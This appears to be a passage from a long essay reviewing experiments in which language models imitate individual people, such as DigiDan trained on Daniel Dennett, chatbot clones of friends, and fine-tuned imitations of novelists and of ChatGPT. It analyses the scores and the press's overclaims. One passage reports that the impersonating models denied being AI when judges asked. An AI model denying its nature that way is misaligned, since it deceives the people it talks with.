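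For ten years, anyone who wrote about deception detectors the way Vogt does had probably worked on them. The simulated Vogt could write that way after a short round of fine-tuning, without any experience of detector projects failing.

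## A language model trained on Daniel Dennett

In 2022 a group of philosophers built a real counterpart to the simulated Vogt by fine-tuning a language model on the works of Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and artificial intelligence. They then put the same questions to the model and to Dennett. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports that experts on Dennett picked his answer out of five about half the time.

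### How the experiment worked

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Anna Strasser, a philosopher in Munich, began the project with Matthew Crosby of the AI company DeepMind. Crosby later withdrew, and Schwitzgebel's son David joined for the final paper. The group had already tried fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on Immanuel Kant's writings and on posts from Schwitzgebel's blog. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett appealed to them partly because, unlike Kant, he could comment on the output. He gave his permission, and they promised not to publish any generated text without his consent. Before the results came out, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) asked in an abstract, *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, to what extent anyone may present such a model's output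 as the imitated author's own view.

The training text was 15 books and 269 articles, most of Dennett's philosophical work. The group called the model DigiDan. They then sent Dennett ten questions on subjects such as God, free will, the self, and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and he answered each in a short paragraph.

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the group presented each question as part of an interview. The prompt gave the question after the word "Interviewer" and ended with Dennett's name, and the model wrote what came next. The group then cut the text to roughly the length of Dennett's answer, ending it at the first full stop after five fewer words than he had used. His answer about robots has 49 words, so the machine's should have ended at the first full stop after 44.

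They discarded any text that was too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which removed about a third of the output. For each question they kept the first four remaining texts, regardless of quality. They also made all quotation marks and dashes uniform, eliminating the kind of typographical clue that probably helped Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers recognise machine-written reviews.

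Three groups of judges took the test. Dennett or Strasser nominated the first group, 25 experts on Dennett's work. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog. Of these, 57 percent reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64 percent had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. Both groups saw five answers to each question in random order, guessed which one was Dennett's, and then rated how much each one resembled something he might say. The remaining 98 were college graduates from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They answered only five questions, and because most of them had probably never read Dennett, their instructions described him only as "a well known philosopher".

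### How often the judges were right

Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted that the experts would get at least 80 percent right. The table gives the actual scores; random guessing would get 20 percent.

| Judges | Number | Correct guesses | Share of answers recognised, if judges otherwise guess evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 39% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 35% |
| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 5% |

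The last column assumes that a judge either recognises Dennett's answer, with probability k, or picks one of the five at random. The expected share of correct guesses is then

k + (1 − k)/5

If experts recognised a fraction k of Dennett's answers and guessed at random among the five options for the rest, their expected score would be k + (1 − k)/5. Their actual score of 51 percent gives k = 0.31/0.8, or about 0.39. The predicted score of 80 percent would have required them to recognise 75 percent of his answers, so they recognised about half as many as predicted.

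Real judges are not this simple. An expert who never recognised Dennett's answer, but could always rule out three of the machine's four answers and then guessed between the remaining two, would be right half the time. The 51 percent result fits this explanation about as well as the previous one, so it doesn't show that 39 percent of Dennett's answers were unmistakable.

None of the 25 experts got all ten questions right, one got nine, and most got between three and eight. This spread doesn't show that some knew Dennett much better than others, because if each expert had a 51 percent chance on every question, we would still expect about 94 percent of them to score between three and eight.

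Dennett's answer got at least as many expert votes as any machine answer on eight of the ten questions. Ties aside, a panel of the same experts choosing the answer with the most votes would have been right on those eight, the score that Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted for individual experts. The five answers therefore contained more evidence of who wrote them than a typical expert used.

On the five-point scale of likeness, where 3 meant "somewhat like what Dennett might say", the experts gave Dennett's answers an average of 3.5 and the machine's 2.3. They had already guessed which answer was Dennett's, and this probably raised their rating of the answer they picked.

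Between 5 and 20 of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer, depending on the question. The second-easiest question asked which aspects of the philosopher David Chalmers's work Dennett found interesting or valuable. It called for Dennett's judgment of another philosopher's work, but an expert may recognise Dennett by his phrasing alone, so a correct guess doesn't show that the machine answers got that judgment wrong.

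### Robots with beliefs

The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and what it would take. It also covered whether a chess machine, to which we attribute beliefs as "convenient fictions", differs in an important way from human beings, who seem to have beliefs in some fuller sense.

Dennett answered that the smart machines we have already built don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on them. He called them "digital boxes of truths" and said the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still the old-fashioned one: "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts picked this answer, about as many as random guessing would produce. Eleven chose a machine answer according to which we could build a robot with beliefs and desires, and "some of the robots we've built already do" have them. Its example was the work of Rodney Brooks's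 group at MIT, whose robots can acquire abilities that "require the attribution of cognitive sophistication". Eight chose a machine answer about the internal representations of chess computers, one chose another machine answer and nobody chose the last.

The two answers disagree about whether any existing machine has beliefs, and they rely on different tests. Dennett's answer requires an agent that can act on what it believes, while the machine's test is whether we have to attribute something like thought to a robot to explain what it can do. The machine's test is close to the one that made Dennett famous. In the 1970s and 1980s he argued that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. A chess program has beliefs by this standard, because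 the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume, for example, that it thinks its queen is in danger and wants to save her.

A reader could accept both answers. Brooks's robots moved around and did things, so they might count as agents in a way that a digital box of truths doesn't. But Dennett's joke about the baby suggests he didn't think anyone had yet built a robot with beliefs.

Schwitzgebel's post *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (The Splintered Mind, 2025) argues that the experts avoided Dennett's answer because it conflicted with the view he had defended for most of his career, not because they were incompetent. Other philosophers also associate him with a generous attitude to machines. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) models its test of free will on Dennett's work. The test depends only on whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat an AI system as an agent that chooses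 between alternatives. An expert who expected Dennett to be this liberal about machines would naturally pick the answer about Brooks.

### Had Dennett changed his mind?

Schwitzgebel has given two accounts of why Dennett's answer seemed so unlike him, and they have different implications for DigiDan.

The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022), the post that first reported the scores, quotes no revised answer but reports Dennett saying that he wished he had added another sentence. Dennett still insisted that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, and that we can predict what they will do by taking the intentional stance, attributing to them beliefs about the pieces and a desire for checkmate. So his answer was incomplete, and the one the experts preferred was arguably closer to his considered view.

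In the 2025 post, Schwitzgebel instead emphasised that Dennett had grown much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career and had warned about "counterfeit people" made with language models. If this scepticism is why Dennett denied that machines have beliefs, DigiDan gave an opinion he used to hold.

Dennett's warnings about AI are fairly weak evidence that he had changed his mind about beliefs. In a 2023 article for The Atlantic, he called for a ban on counterfeit people because they could destroy trust and allow powerful companies to manipulate the public. Some critics thought this contradicted his intentional stance, under which a convincing chatbot might really have beliefs. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* rejects the criticism. Treating current AI systems as believers is useful in some contexts and fails in others, and something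 can have beliefs without being a person. A philosopher could consistently think that a chess program has a few beliefs and that selling counterfeit people should be a crime.

Dennett died on 19 April 2024 (*The Death of Dennett and The End of Materialism*, Against Professional Philosophy, 2024), so nobody can ask him which explanation is right. As far as the published results show, he also answered each question only once. If he had answered the robot question again a month later without looking at his first answer, we would know how closely he agreed with himself. It would be unfair to expect a model to agree with him more closely than that.

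DigiDan could not follow a change of mind. Fine-tuning treats a sentence from one of Dennett's early books the same as one from a late essay, and there was much more text in which he was generous to machines. Schwitzgebel describes a digital replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. A reader of his blog suggested giving more weight to recent writing. Schwitzgebel agreed this should be possible but warned that a model may give strange or unstable results if it depends too heavily on a small body of text. Another correspondent thought that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, so a model would have to question itself to do the same. A user who wants current advice from a simulated Vogt has the same problem. If she changed her mind about a method last spring, nine years of older posts would outweigh the new ones.

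### Free will, and some bad answers

The experts also preferred a machine answer to the question of whether human beings have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that people who ask this already illustrate the answer, because they can ask for reasons and consider whether the reasons persuade them. Without that freedom, he added, "We'd have to institutionalize you". Eleven of the 25 experts chose a machine answer that called the question huge and complex, said there are different types of freedom, and gave the example of not being physically constrained.

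Distinguishing types of freedom is a standard move among compatibilists, philosophers who think free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so it was reasonable for the model to make this move. But the model's answer, unlike Dennett's, contains no argument, and it doesn't say whether human beings have free will. The group's rule for trimming the text ended the answer after one example, before it reached a view that an expert might have recognised as wrong.

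The other answers on free will show how the model could go wrong. One answer is that most people "don't want any kind of freedom worth having" because they have no appetite for risk or novelty. This is a complaint about people and doesn't answer the question. In another, the supposed Dennett is working on a book called *Freedom Evolves* that will appear next year, and discusses "what I call the illusion of free will". Dennett published *Freedom Evolves* in 2003, so the answer was about twenty years out of date. The remark about illusion is also misleading, because Dennett spent much of his career defending free will.

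Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were pretty good, but that a few were nonsense or got nothing right about his views. He said a few of the best were ones he would "sign on to without further ado". His assessment is better evidence about the answers' content than the experts' votes. However, he knew which answers came from the machine, and agreeing with a sentence is easier than producing it.

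### Content without the wit

Schwitzgebel judged in 2025 that DigiDan had captured Dennett's content better than his style, because its prose lacked his wit and sparkle. The simulated Vogt had the opposite problem, reproducing Vogt's manner but not her judgment. Schwitzgebel's assessment also seems to conflict with *Individual Turing Test*, in which further training mainly captured style.

One likely reason is that Dennett defended the same few positions in book after book, so a model could lower its loss by learning those positions, just as it could by learning his favourite phrases. His jokes are hard to predict because a good joke is seldom the most probable next sentence. Vogt's opinion of detectors appears nowhere in her posts, so fine-tuning could not have taught it.

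The ten questions therefore tested opinions that Dennett had often published, and DigiDan could do well on them without being able to judge a new argument as he would have. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of his teacher called e-Schwitz, argues that every such replica must trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, and one that is too inventive no longer resembles the person. Sharma compares a replica to a program that recommends restaurants, which should suggest new places similar to the ones a customer already likes. The comparison works less well for a philosopher or a researcher, whose next idea may be valuable because it departs from everything they wrote before.

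### What the group claimed and what the press reported

When the group presented its first results, audiences sometimes objected that DigiDan might only be repeating Dennett's sentences, in which case the experts would have been choosing something Dennett really had written. The Splintered Mind's *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022) describes two checks. The plagiarism program Turnitin found 5 percent overall similarity between the machine answers and its comparison texts, where anything below 10 to 15 percent is normal for original work, and it matched no passage to the training texts. Because Turnitin doesn't reveal how it works, the group also searched for identical strings of words and found five of seven words or more and sixteen of six words. These were book titles and stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a". By contrast,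 Gemini's imitations of Amazon reviewers contained hundreds of sentences copied whole. A reader asked whether the group had compared Dennett's own answers with his earlier work in the same way, which would have been a useful baseline.

Schwitzgebel concluded from this that the model could produce new Dennett-like prose that experts often mistook for Dennett's own. He added that it "by no means follows" that DigiDan thinks like a philosopher, and he told Vice, "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett." The linguist Emily Bender said in the same article that nobody should be surprised if a model fine-tuned on Dennett sounds like him, and that the text means nothing to GPT-3.

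Vice printed these cautions under a headline announcing a successful impersonation. AI Data & Analytics Network's *AI Impersonates Philosopher in New Study* went further and called the model's answers "indistinguishable from his own". This is wrong. Experts who couldn't tell the answers apart would have guessed correctly about 50 times out of 250, and these experts did so about 127 times. DigiDan clearly failed an indistinguishability test with the experts and the blog readers, and came close to passing only with people who mostly didn't know Dennett's work. The group trained the model on Dennett's books and articles, but *GPT-3 AI Successfully Mimics Philosopher Daniel Dennett* (2022) reported that the training data consisted of his answers to a range of questions on subjects such as free will and animal pain. If those had been the test questions, the model would have seen the right answers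 in advance.

### Limits of the test

Each judgment depended on one short paragraph. The answers by Dennett that the group printed are 40 and 49 words long, which leaves little room for reasoning. Nobody could ask a follow-up question. Schwitzgebel emphasised that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a machine. He had "no doubt" that experts who could talk to DigiDan at length would soon have realised that it wasn't Dennett. He suggested to Vice that a proper Turing test should use judges who understand chatbots and know their weaknesses.

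After the first results appeared, Schwitzgebel also found that he had cut three of the 40 machine answers at the wrong point. One was the answer about chess computers that eight experts chose. It should have ended after its first sentence under the group's rule, but the experts also saw the second. The mistakes affected the hardest question and two of the three easiest, and he reported that leaving those questions out would not materially change the results.

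The experiment did not test whether DigiDan could reason. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, told Vice that he and his colleagues had tested GPT-3's reasoning by asking it why a person would sit in the front or the back of a car. The usual explanation is that people sit in the front of a friend's car and in the back of a taxi, but GPT-3 offered reasons such as the person's height. Researchers could have tested DigiDan in a similar way by giving it an argument that Dennett had never discussed, asking it where the argument fails, and comparing its reasons with his.

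GPT-3 is now an old model, and it could not look up Dennett's books while it answered. A current model that could search them would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about *Freedom Evolves* and might write better jokes, so the 51 percent is weak evidence of how experts would do today. Later tests, with newer models and with judges who know the person or write for a living, are better evidence.

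## Later tests with friends and professional writers as judges

The judges in the Dennett experiment read one short paragraph at a time and could not reply. In newer tests, people have chatted live with a model imitating a friend, and trained writers have compared machine and human imitations of famous authors. Many of these judges still picked the machine.

### A guessing game among friends

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapts Alan Turing's 1950 game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players. In this version, the Personal Imitation Game, all three players know one another. One hidden player chats as himself, the other impersonates him, and the judge has ten minutes to work out which is which.

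The players had to plan something together, such as getting a frightened baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper or stopping a runaway train. Anyone who asked unrelated personal questions lost the round's prize money, so a judge couldn't identify his friend by asking what he had given him for his last birthday.

Ten groups of three students first played without any AI. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 percent, which is too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing. Judges who chose wrong still rated their confidence at 72 percent on average. Close friendship seems to have helped impersonators as well as judges. Of the three closest groups, two got every round right and one got every round wrong.

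The researchers then built a chatbot clone of the paper's lead author. They collected 434,085 messages from his conversations on six platforms between 2013 and 2024, 39 percent of which he had written. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and spent an hour writing an autobiography. The clone used Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompting and no fine-tuning. Before each reply, a search program found the 50 passages in the archive most similar to the current chat, and the model received them along with the other material. The clone then waited and "typed" its reply at a human speed.

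The choice of messages changed the clone's character. An early version that drew only on WhatsApp, which the author used with his family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirty. A simulated Vogt built from public posts would presumably sound like Vogt in public and might miss how she talks with her own group about a doubtful project.

Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played against the clone without being told that one of the players was an AI. In one round the clone took the author's place, a friend impersonated him, and another friend judged. The judges thought the clone was the real author in 7 of 10 games. In a later round the author played against his clone, and the judges chose the clone in 7 of 20 games.

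These numbers are too small to show whether the clone passed. Judges who guessed every time would average ten right answers, and they would score at least as far from ten as 13 about a quarter of the time. The judges would have needed 15 to rule out guessing by the usual standard. But the result is also consistent with judges who can spot the clone four times in five. The author was at a disadvantage because he was answering two chats at once, and the friends had already read the clone's messages in the earlier round. The test also involved cloning only one man, who helped build the system and chose his own friends as judges.

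### Which cues the friends used

After the games, the researchers asked the players what they had relied on and sorted the answers into twelve cues. Most of the all-human groups used four of them: word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and sociability. Players rarely mentioned values and preferences, the cue closest to judgment.

It is harder to say whether the cues helped, because the researchers did not relate individual cues to correct guesses. Of the seven judges who preferred the clone to the real author, five said they had relied on his writing style and four mentioned his personality. Without the same count for the thirteen judges who were right, we can't tell whether style misled those five or whether nearly all the judges relied on it.

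The friends who noticed something wrong often complained that the clone overdid the style. It opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format, and it said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, though the author usually saves it for the end. Others complained about its behavior. One friend called the clone incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the author "would've pushed back". Another expected him to take more initiative. These cues are better evidence of how a person deals with a problem than his emojis are. But the prompt's instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged the clone from arguing, so a better prompt might remove this difference.

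One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The clone saw the same exchange and didn't react to it.

### Twelve people and their acquaintances

In *IMPersona*, a larger study of the same kind, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) imitated 12 people in different ways and recruited 114 of their acquaintances as judges. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The judges knew the purpose of the study. Some conversations began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

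| Partner | Judges took it for the person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with stored memories | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The judges mistook their real acquaintance for an AI in 29 percent of conversations, so an imitation's success rate should be compared with 71 percent rather than 100. The Llama model did much better than the leading models of its time, although it has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than they have. With only 500 examples of a person's messages it matched Claude, and the computing for the fine-tuning cost less than five dollars. The prompted models tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic.

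The stored memories were summaries of a person's old conversations, grouped into broader themes. Another model searched them during the chat. Adding them to the fine-tuned Llama raised its rating on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 and lowered it on general topics from 3.5 to 3.2. The Llama model sometimes brought up a remembered detail where it didn't belong. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings, and the drop especially could be chance. But they go in the direction one would expect if knowing about a person and talking like them are separate abilities.

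### Everyday chat and opinions

The best evidence that imitating someone's style and reproducing their judgment are separate comes from *Individual Turing Test*, a study of one volunteer who contributed about ten years of private messages. Researchers built five imitations of the volunteer from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one on the messages. Two others could look things up in the messages, one with a search program and the other with a memory system. The last two each combined fine-tuning with one of these tools.

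The researchers put 60 questions to the volunteer and the imitations. Half were small talk, such as what news they had seen recently, and half asked for opinions, such as whether they cared more about facts or opinions when reading news. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely the volunteer was to have given them. They ranked the real answers first most often. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile also ranked the answers, and significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real person.

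Fine-tuning mainly captured style, so it helped most with the small talk, where tone and brevity matter, while access to the messages helped most with the opinions. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a person's style and views separately, because the imitations started from the same model, used messages by the same person and faced the same judges. If a model learned both together, the same method should have been better for both. A builder can therefore improve an imitation's small talk without improving its opinions as much.

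The evidence is limited because it comes from one volunteer, and the judges ranked answers by how plausible they were, not by whether they agreed with the volunteer's real opinion. The researchers also show the split between the two kinds of question only in a chart.

One printed example suggests how much that matters. Asked whether the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities because "you get to meet all kinds of people" there. The judges' favourite imitation reached the same conclusion for a different reason, answering that small cities were too slow to live in. The imitation that had only been through fine-tuning called it a tough question, said both had their appeal and asked the judge's opinion. It still ranked slightly above an imitation that had access to the messages and, like the volunteer, leaned towards big cities.

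This is only one question, but the overall ranking is consistent with it. The fine-tuned model without access to the messages beat the model with search but no fine-tuning in 61 percent of comparisons, even though half the questions were about opinions. An overall likeness score may therefore favour an imitation that gets the manner right over one that gets the views right. The combined versions did best.

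When the researchers gave the best imitation more years of the volunteer's message history, its word overlap with the real answers increased until the history covered about eight years, then levelled off or fell slightly. They suspect that the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer no longer had.

### Separate scores for separate abilities

Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, tried to score the parts of an imitation separately. They used replies from Chinese microblogs, Telegram messages, and dialogue from eight novels. In one task, a model reads a person's earlier replies and picks the real next reply from four candidates. In another, the model writes a reply itself, and GPT-5 picks the candidate most similar to the model's reply.

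The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the real reply 76 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to write the reply itself, GPT-5 matched that reply to the real one only 48 percent of the time. Users of a simulated researcher need it to produce what the researcher would say, which is evidently harder than recognising it.

Three of the six abilities concern content:

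- repeating an opinion the person has already stated;
- using shared memories;
- giving reasons as the person does.

The others (pet words, tone and sentence structure) concern expression. Averaged over the tasks, the models did best on pet words and opinions. Du and colleagues are inconsistent about which abilities were weakest. They always name memory, but they add tone in their results, sentence structure in their abstract and stable opinions in their conclusion.

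Du and colleagues counted a reply toward the opinion score only if it clearly repeated an opinion in the person's history. Their instructions excluded new opinions on new topics, "even if they seem plausible for the user", so the high score doesn't show that models can work out what a person thinks. Such a test could never include Vogt's unpublished view of deception detectors. The reasoning score is closer to judgment, but it also depends on a familiar pattern. In one example, a user had once inferred that a house was well heated because its roof had no snow, and later argued that a vehicle had probably not been drifting on the ice because the river channel was narrow.

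GPT-5 also labelled which ability each reply required, wrote the wrong options for the Telegram questions and judged the models' own replies. A version of GPT-5 was one of the models tested. In checks on 50 items, GPT-5 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the judging, but the checks didn't cover the labels.

### Trained writers judging famous styles

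Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested imitation at a much higher standard of writing. They asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with examples of the author's writing. The judges were 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw a human and a machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

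The MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one model per author, and repeated the comparison. This time the MFA readers preferred the models' passages.

| Readers | Question | Chose the machine, prompted | Chose the machine, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
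| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The headline results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For the fine-tuned models, the MFA readers' odds ratio on style was 8.16. This divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, so if readers choose the machine with probability p, it equals

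(p / (1 − p))²

If p = 0.74, the odds are about 2.85, and the square of the odds is about 8.1. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means that about three in four MFA readers chose the machine's text, not eight in nine. I calculated the percentages for the prompted models from their odds ratios in the same way.

The reversal happened partly because fine-tuning removed habits that trained readers dislike. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers had tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-written. Clichés explained about a sixth of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterward. The general readers hadn't minded machine-sounding prose.

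The results varied by author. Readers of both kinds together chose the fine-tuned model's style more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors. The median share was 83 percent, and the middle half of authors ranged from 70 to 94 percent. For quality, the median was 67 percent. Fine-tuning raised the share choosing the machine's style by 67 percentage points for one author, the largest gain, and lowered it by 12 for another. The amount of text an author had published made little difference.

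Cost would not prevent anyone from building a simulated Vogt. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The median is about 0.3 percent of what the MFA writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, although it excludes the work of turning short passages into a coherent book.

These results seem to conflict with the study of scientific abstracts described earlier, in which fine-tuning for an author's style sharply lowered quality. Differences in the models or the kind of writing may explain this. A literary passage can succeed through its voice, whereas an abstract also has to report a finding correctly.

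The human passages in this study were also imitations. Readers never compared the fine-tuned model's imitation of Han Kang with her own writing, so the study shows that the model imitates her better than most trained writers do, but not that readers would mistake its work for hers.

### People who can spot machine text

Readers are not always fooled. In the study by Shi and colleagues, judges were more accurate if they texted the person more often or had more experience with AI, and nothing else about them predicted accuracy. Even close friends and siblings did badly if they rarely texted the person. Most of the judges were computer science students, so people with less AI experience might be easier to fool.

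Some judges identified the AI by asking about something recent, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. The models couldn't answer these questions convincingly. Asking directly whether the partner was an AI didn't work, because the models denied it. The successful questions relied on the models' lack of current information, which web access would partly fix.

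Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer published stronger evidence about experienced users in 2025. They hired people to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by humans or machines. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine text to disguise it. These readers looked for typical AI vocabulary, formality and a lack of originality. Nobody knows how well they would do with a model fine-tuned on a single author, which may have lost the habits they look for.

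This skill is of limited use for judging a simulated researcher. Vogt's colleagues already know that the simulation is a machine. They need to find out whether its advice matches what she would have given, and they can't learn that by spotting an overused phrase.

### Decisions nobody compared

None of these studies tested whether an imitation would decide as the person would on a new problem, though some came close. In the Personal Imitation Game, the author and his clone had to plan for the same emergency in the same chat, and the researchers asked a friend which of the two sounded like the author. They could have asked each of them separately, before the chat, what they would do and why, and then compared the plans. *Individual Turing Test* had the volunteer's own answers to 30 opinion questions and could have counted how often each imitation took the same side, though these were long-standing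 preferences, not new problems.

Chakrabarty and colleagues specified the content of each passage in detail, so the human writers and the models chose words, rhythm and point of view but not what to write about. A researcher's judgment lies largely in choosing the subject. Testing whether a model can reproduce a novelist's judgment would require letting it pick its own subject and comparing the result with the novelist's next book.

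## Small models that copied ChatGPT's manner but not its accuracy

When the original is itself a language model, researchers can give it and its copy the same exam and compare their scores. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) did this with ChatGPT. Crowd raters liked the copies nearly as much as ChatGPT, but imitation training hardly improved the copies' exam scores and sometimes lowered them. The work dates from 2023 and the models are tiny by present standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

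At the time, several groups were making cheap chatbots by collecting ChatGPT's answers and fine-tuning an open model on them. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

### The raters and the exam

Gudibande and colleagues started from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. All three were base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The imitation data came mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, and they varied the amount from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

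Without knowing which was which, 71 crowd workers compared a copy's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They judged about 70 percent of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. This figure counts ties as successes, so a perfect copy would score above 50 percent. It would score 70 percent if raters called 40 percent of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

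The exam consisted of standard benchmarks for general knowledge, factual questions, programming and school mathematics. The copies trained on broad conversation did no better than their base models on any of these, and did worse on some. The table compares LLaMA with its imitation version. For the three measures of manner, the ChatGPT column shows how well a second ChatGPT answer matched the first, which is about as close as a copy could come. The last row is for the 13-billion-parameter models.

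| Measure | LLaMA | LLaMA after imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on Natural Questions, a test of facts | 20 | 15 | 31 |

Word overlap with ChatGPT's answers also more than doubled, from 19.5 to 42.5, where a second ChatGPT answer scored 49.2.

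The raters and the benchmarks may have tested different things. The researchers removed programming prompts from the human test because crowd workers couldn't assess them reliably, and many of the remaining requests probably had no single right answer. A copy may really have been as good as ChatGPT at drafting a friendly email. Gudibande and colleagues think the raters missed factual errors because they lacked expertise or time. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by having experts rate the same answers.

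### A confident answer about reinforcement learning

One of their examples shows what a rater would have had to notice. Someone asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a program by trial and error. REINFORCE lets the program finish an attempt and then makes its actions more likely if the total reward was high. This is noisy, because a good attempt can contain bad actions. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how well things should go from a given situation, and compare each action's result with that estimate.

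ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. It opens with an overview, lists the differences, including the critic that actor-critic adds, and ends with a summary. The copy's answer has the same layout and sounds just as sure, but it first says that actor-critic uses a single critic whereas REINFORCE has a separate one for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic. The copy then says that REINFORCE learns the policy and the actor separately, though the actor is the policy.

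A specialist would reject this answer on the first point. Someone who needs to ask the question can't do that, and probably sees two equally good answers. The invented papers that got past model reviewers had the same advantage, but the imitating model's mistake is easier to catch because anyone can look up REINFORCE.

### What the imitation data taught

Like Vogt's hedges, ChatGPT's lists and tone appear in nearly every example, whereas a fact may appear only once. The knowledge has to come from pre-training, the original training on a huge amount of text, roughly a thousand times more than the imitation data. Fine-tuning on the imitation data taught LLaMA to present what it already knew in ChatGPT's manner. Using a larger base model improved the copies, but adding more imitation data made little difference.

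Imitation may even have trained the copies to guess. If ChatGPT correctly names an obscure actor who was not in LLaMA's training data, training LLaMA on that answer rewards it for producing a name it has no basis for. Gudibande and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work and do not test it, but it would account for some of the drop from 20 to 15.

Narrower imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, and trained the 13-billion model on them instead. It scored 27, closing seven of the eleven points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. The copies also reproduced some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text. The study shows that training on a broad sample of a stronger model's conversation is a poor way to acquire its knowledge, but not that imitation can never transfer ability. The researchers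 say they tried only simple methods.

The exam also measured only the copies' competence. Nobody checked how often they made the same mistakes as ChatGPT, which would have been more relevant to the question about a simulated Vogt.

### Learning from worked solutions

Later small models have gained real ability from imitation, mainly because developers now train them on long worked solutions by models that reason step by step, rather than on finished answers.

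The best-known early examples are the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its model R1. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on logic, arithmetic and common-sense problems. The six averaged 90.0 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the models they were built from and 97.2 percent for R1. On syllogisms, the average rose from 83.9 to 96.4 percent, so this imitation worked by the standard of the 2023 exam.

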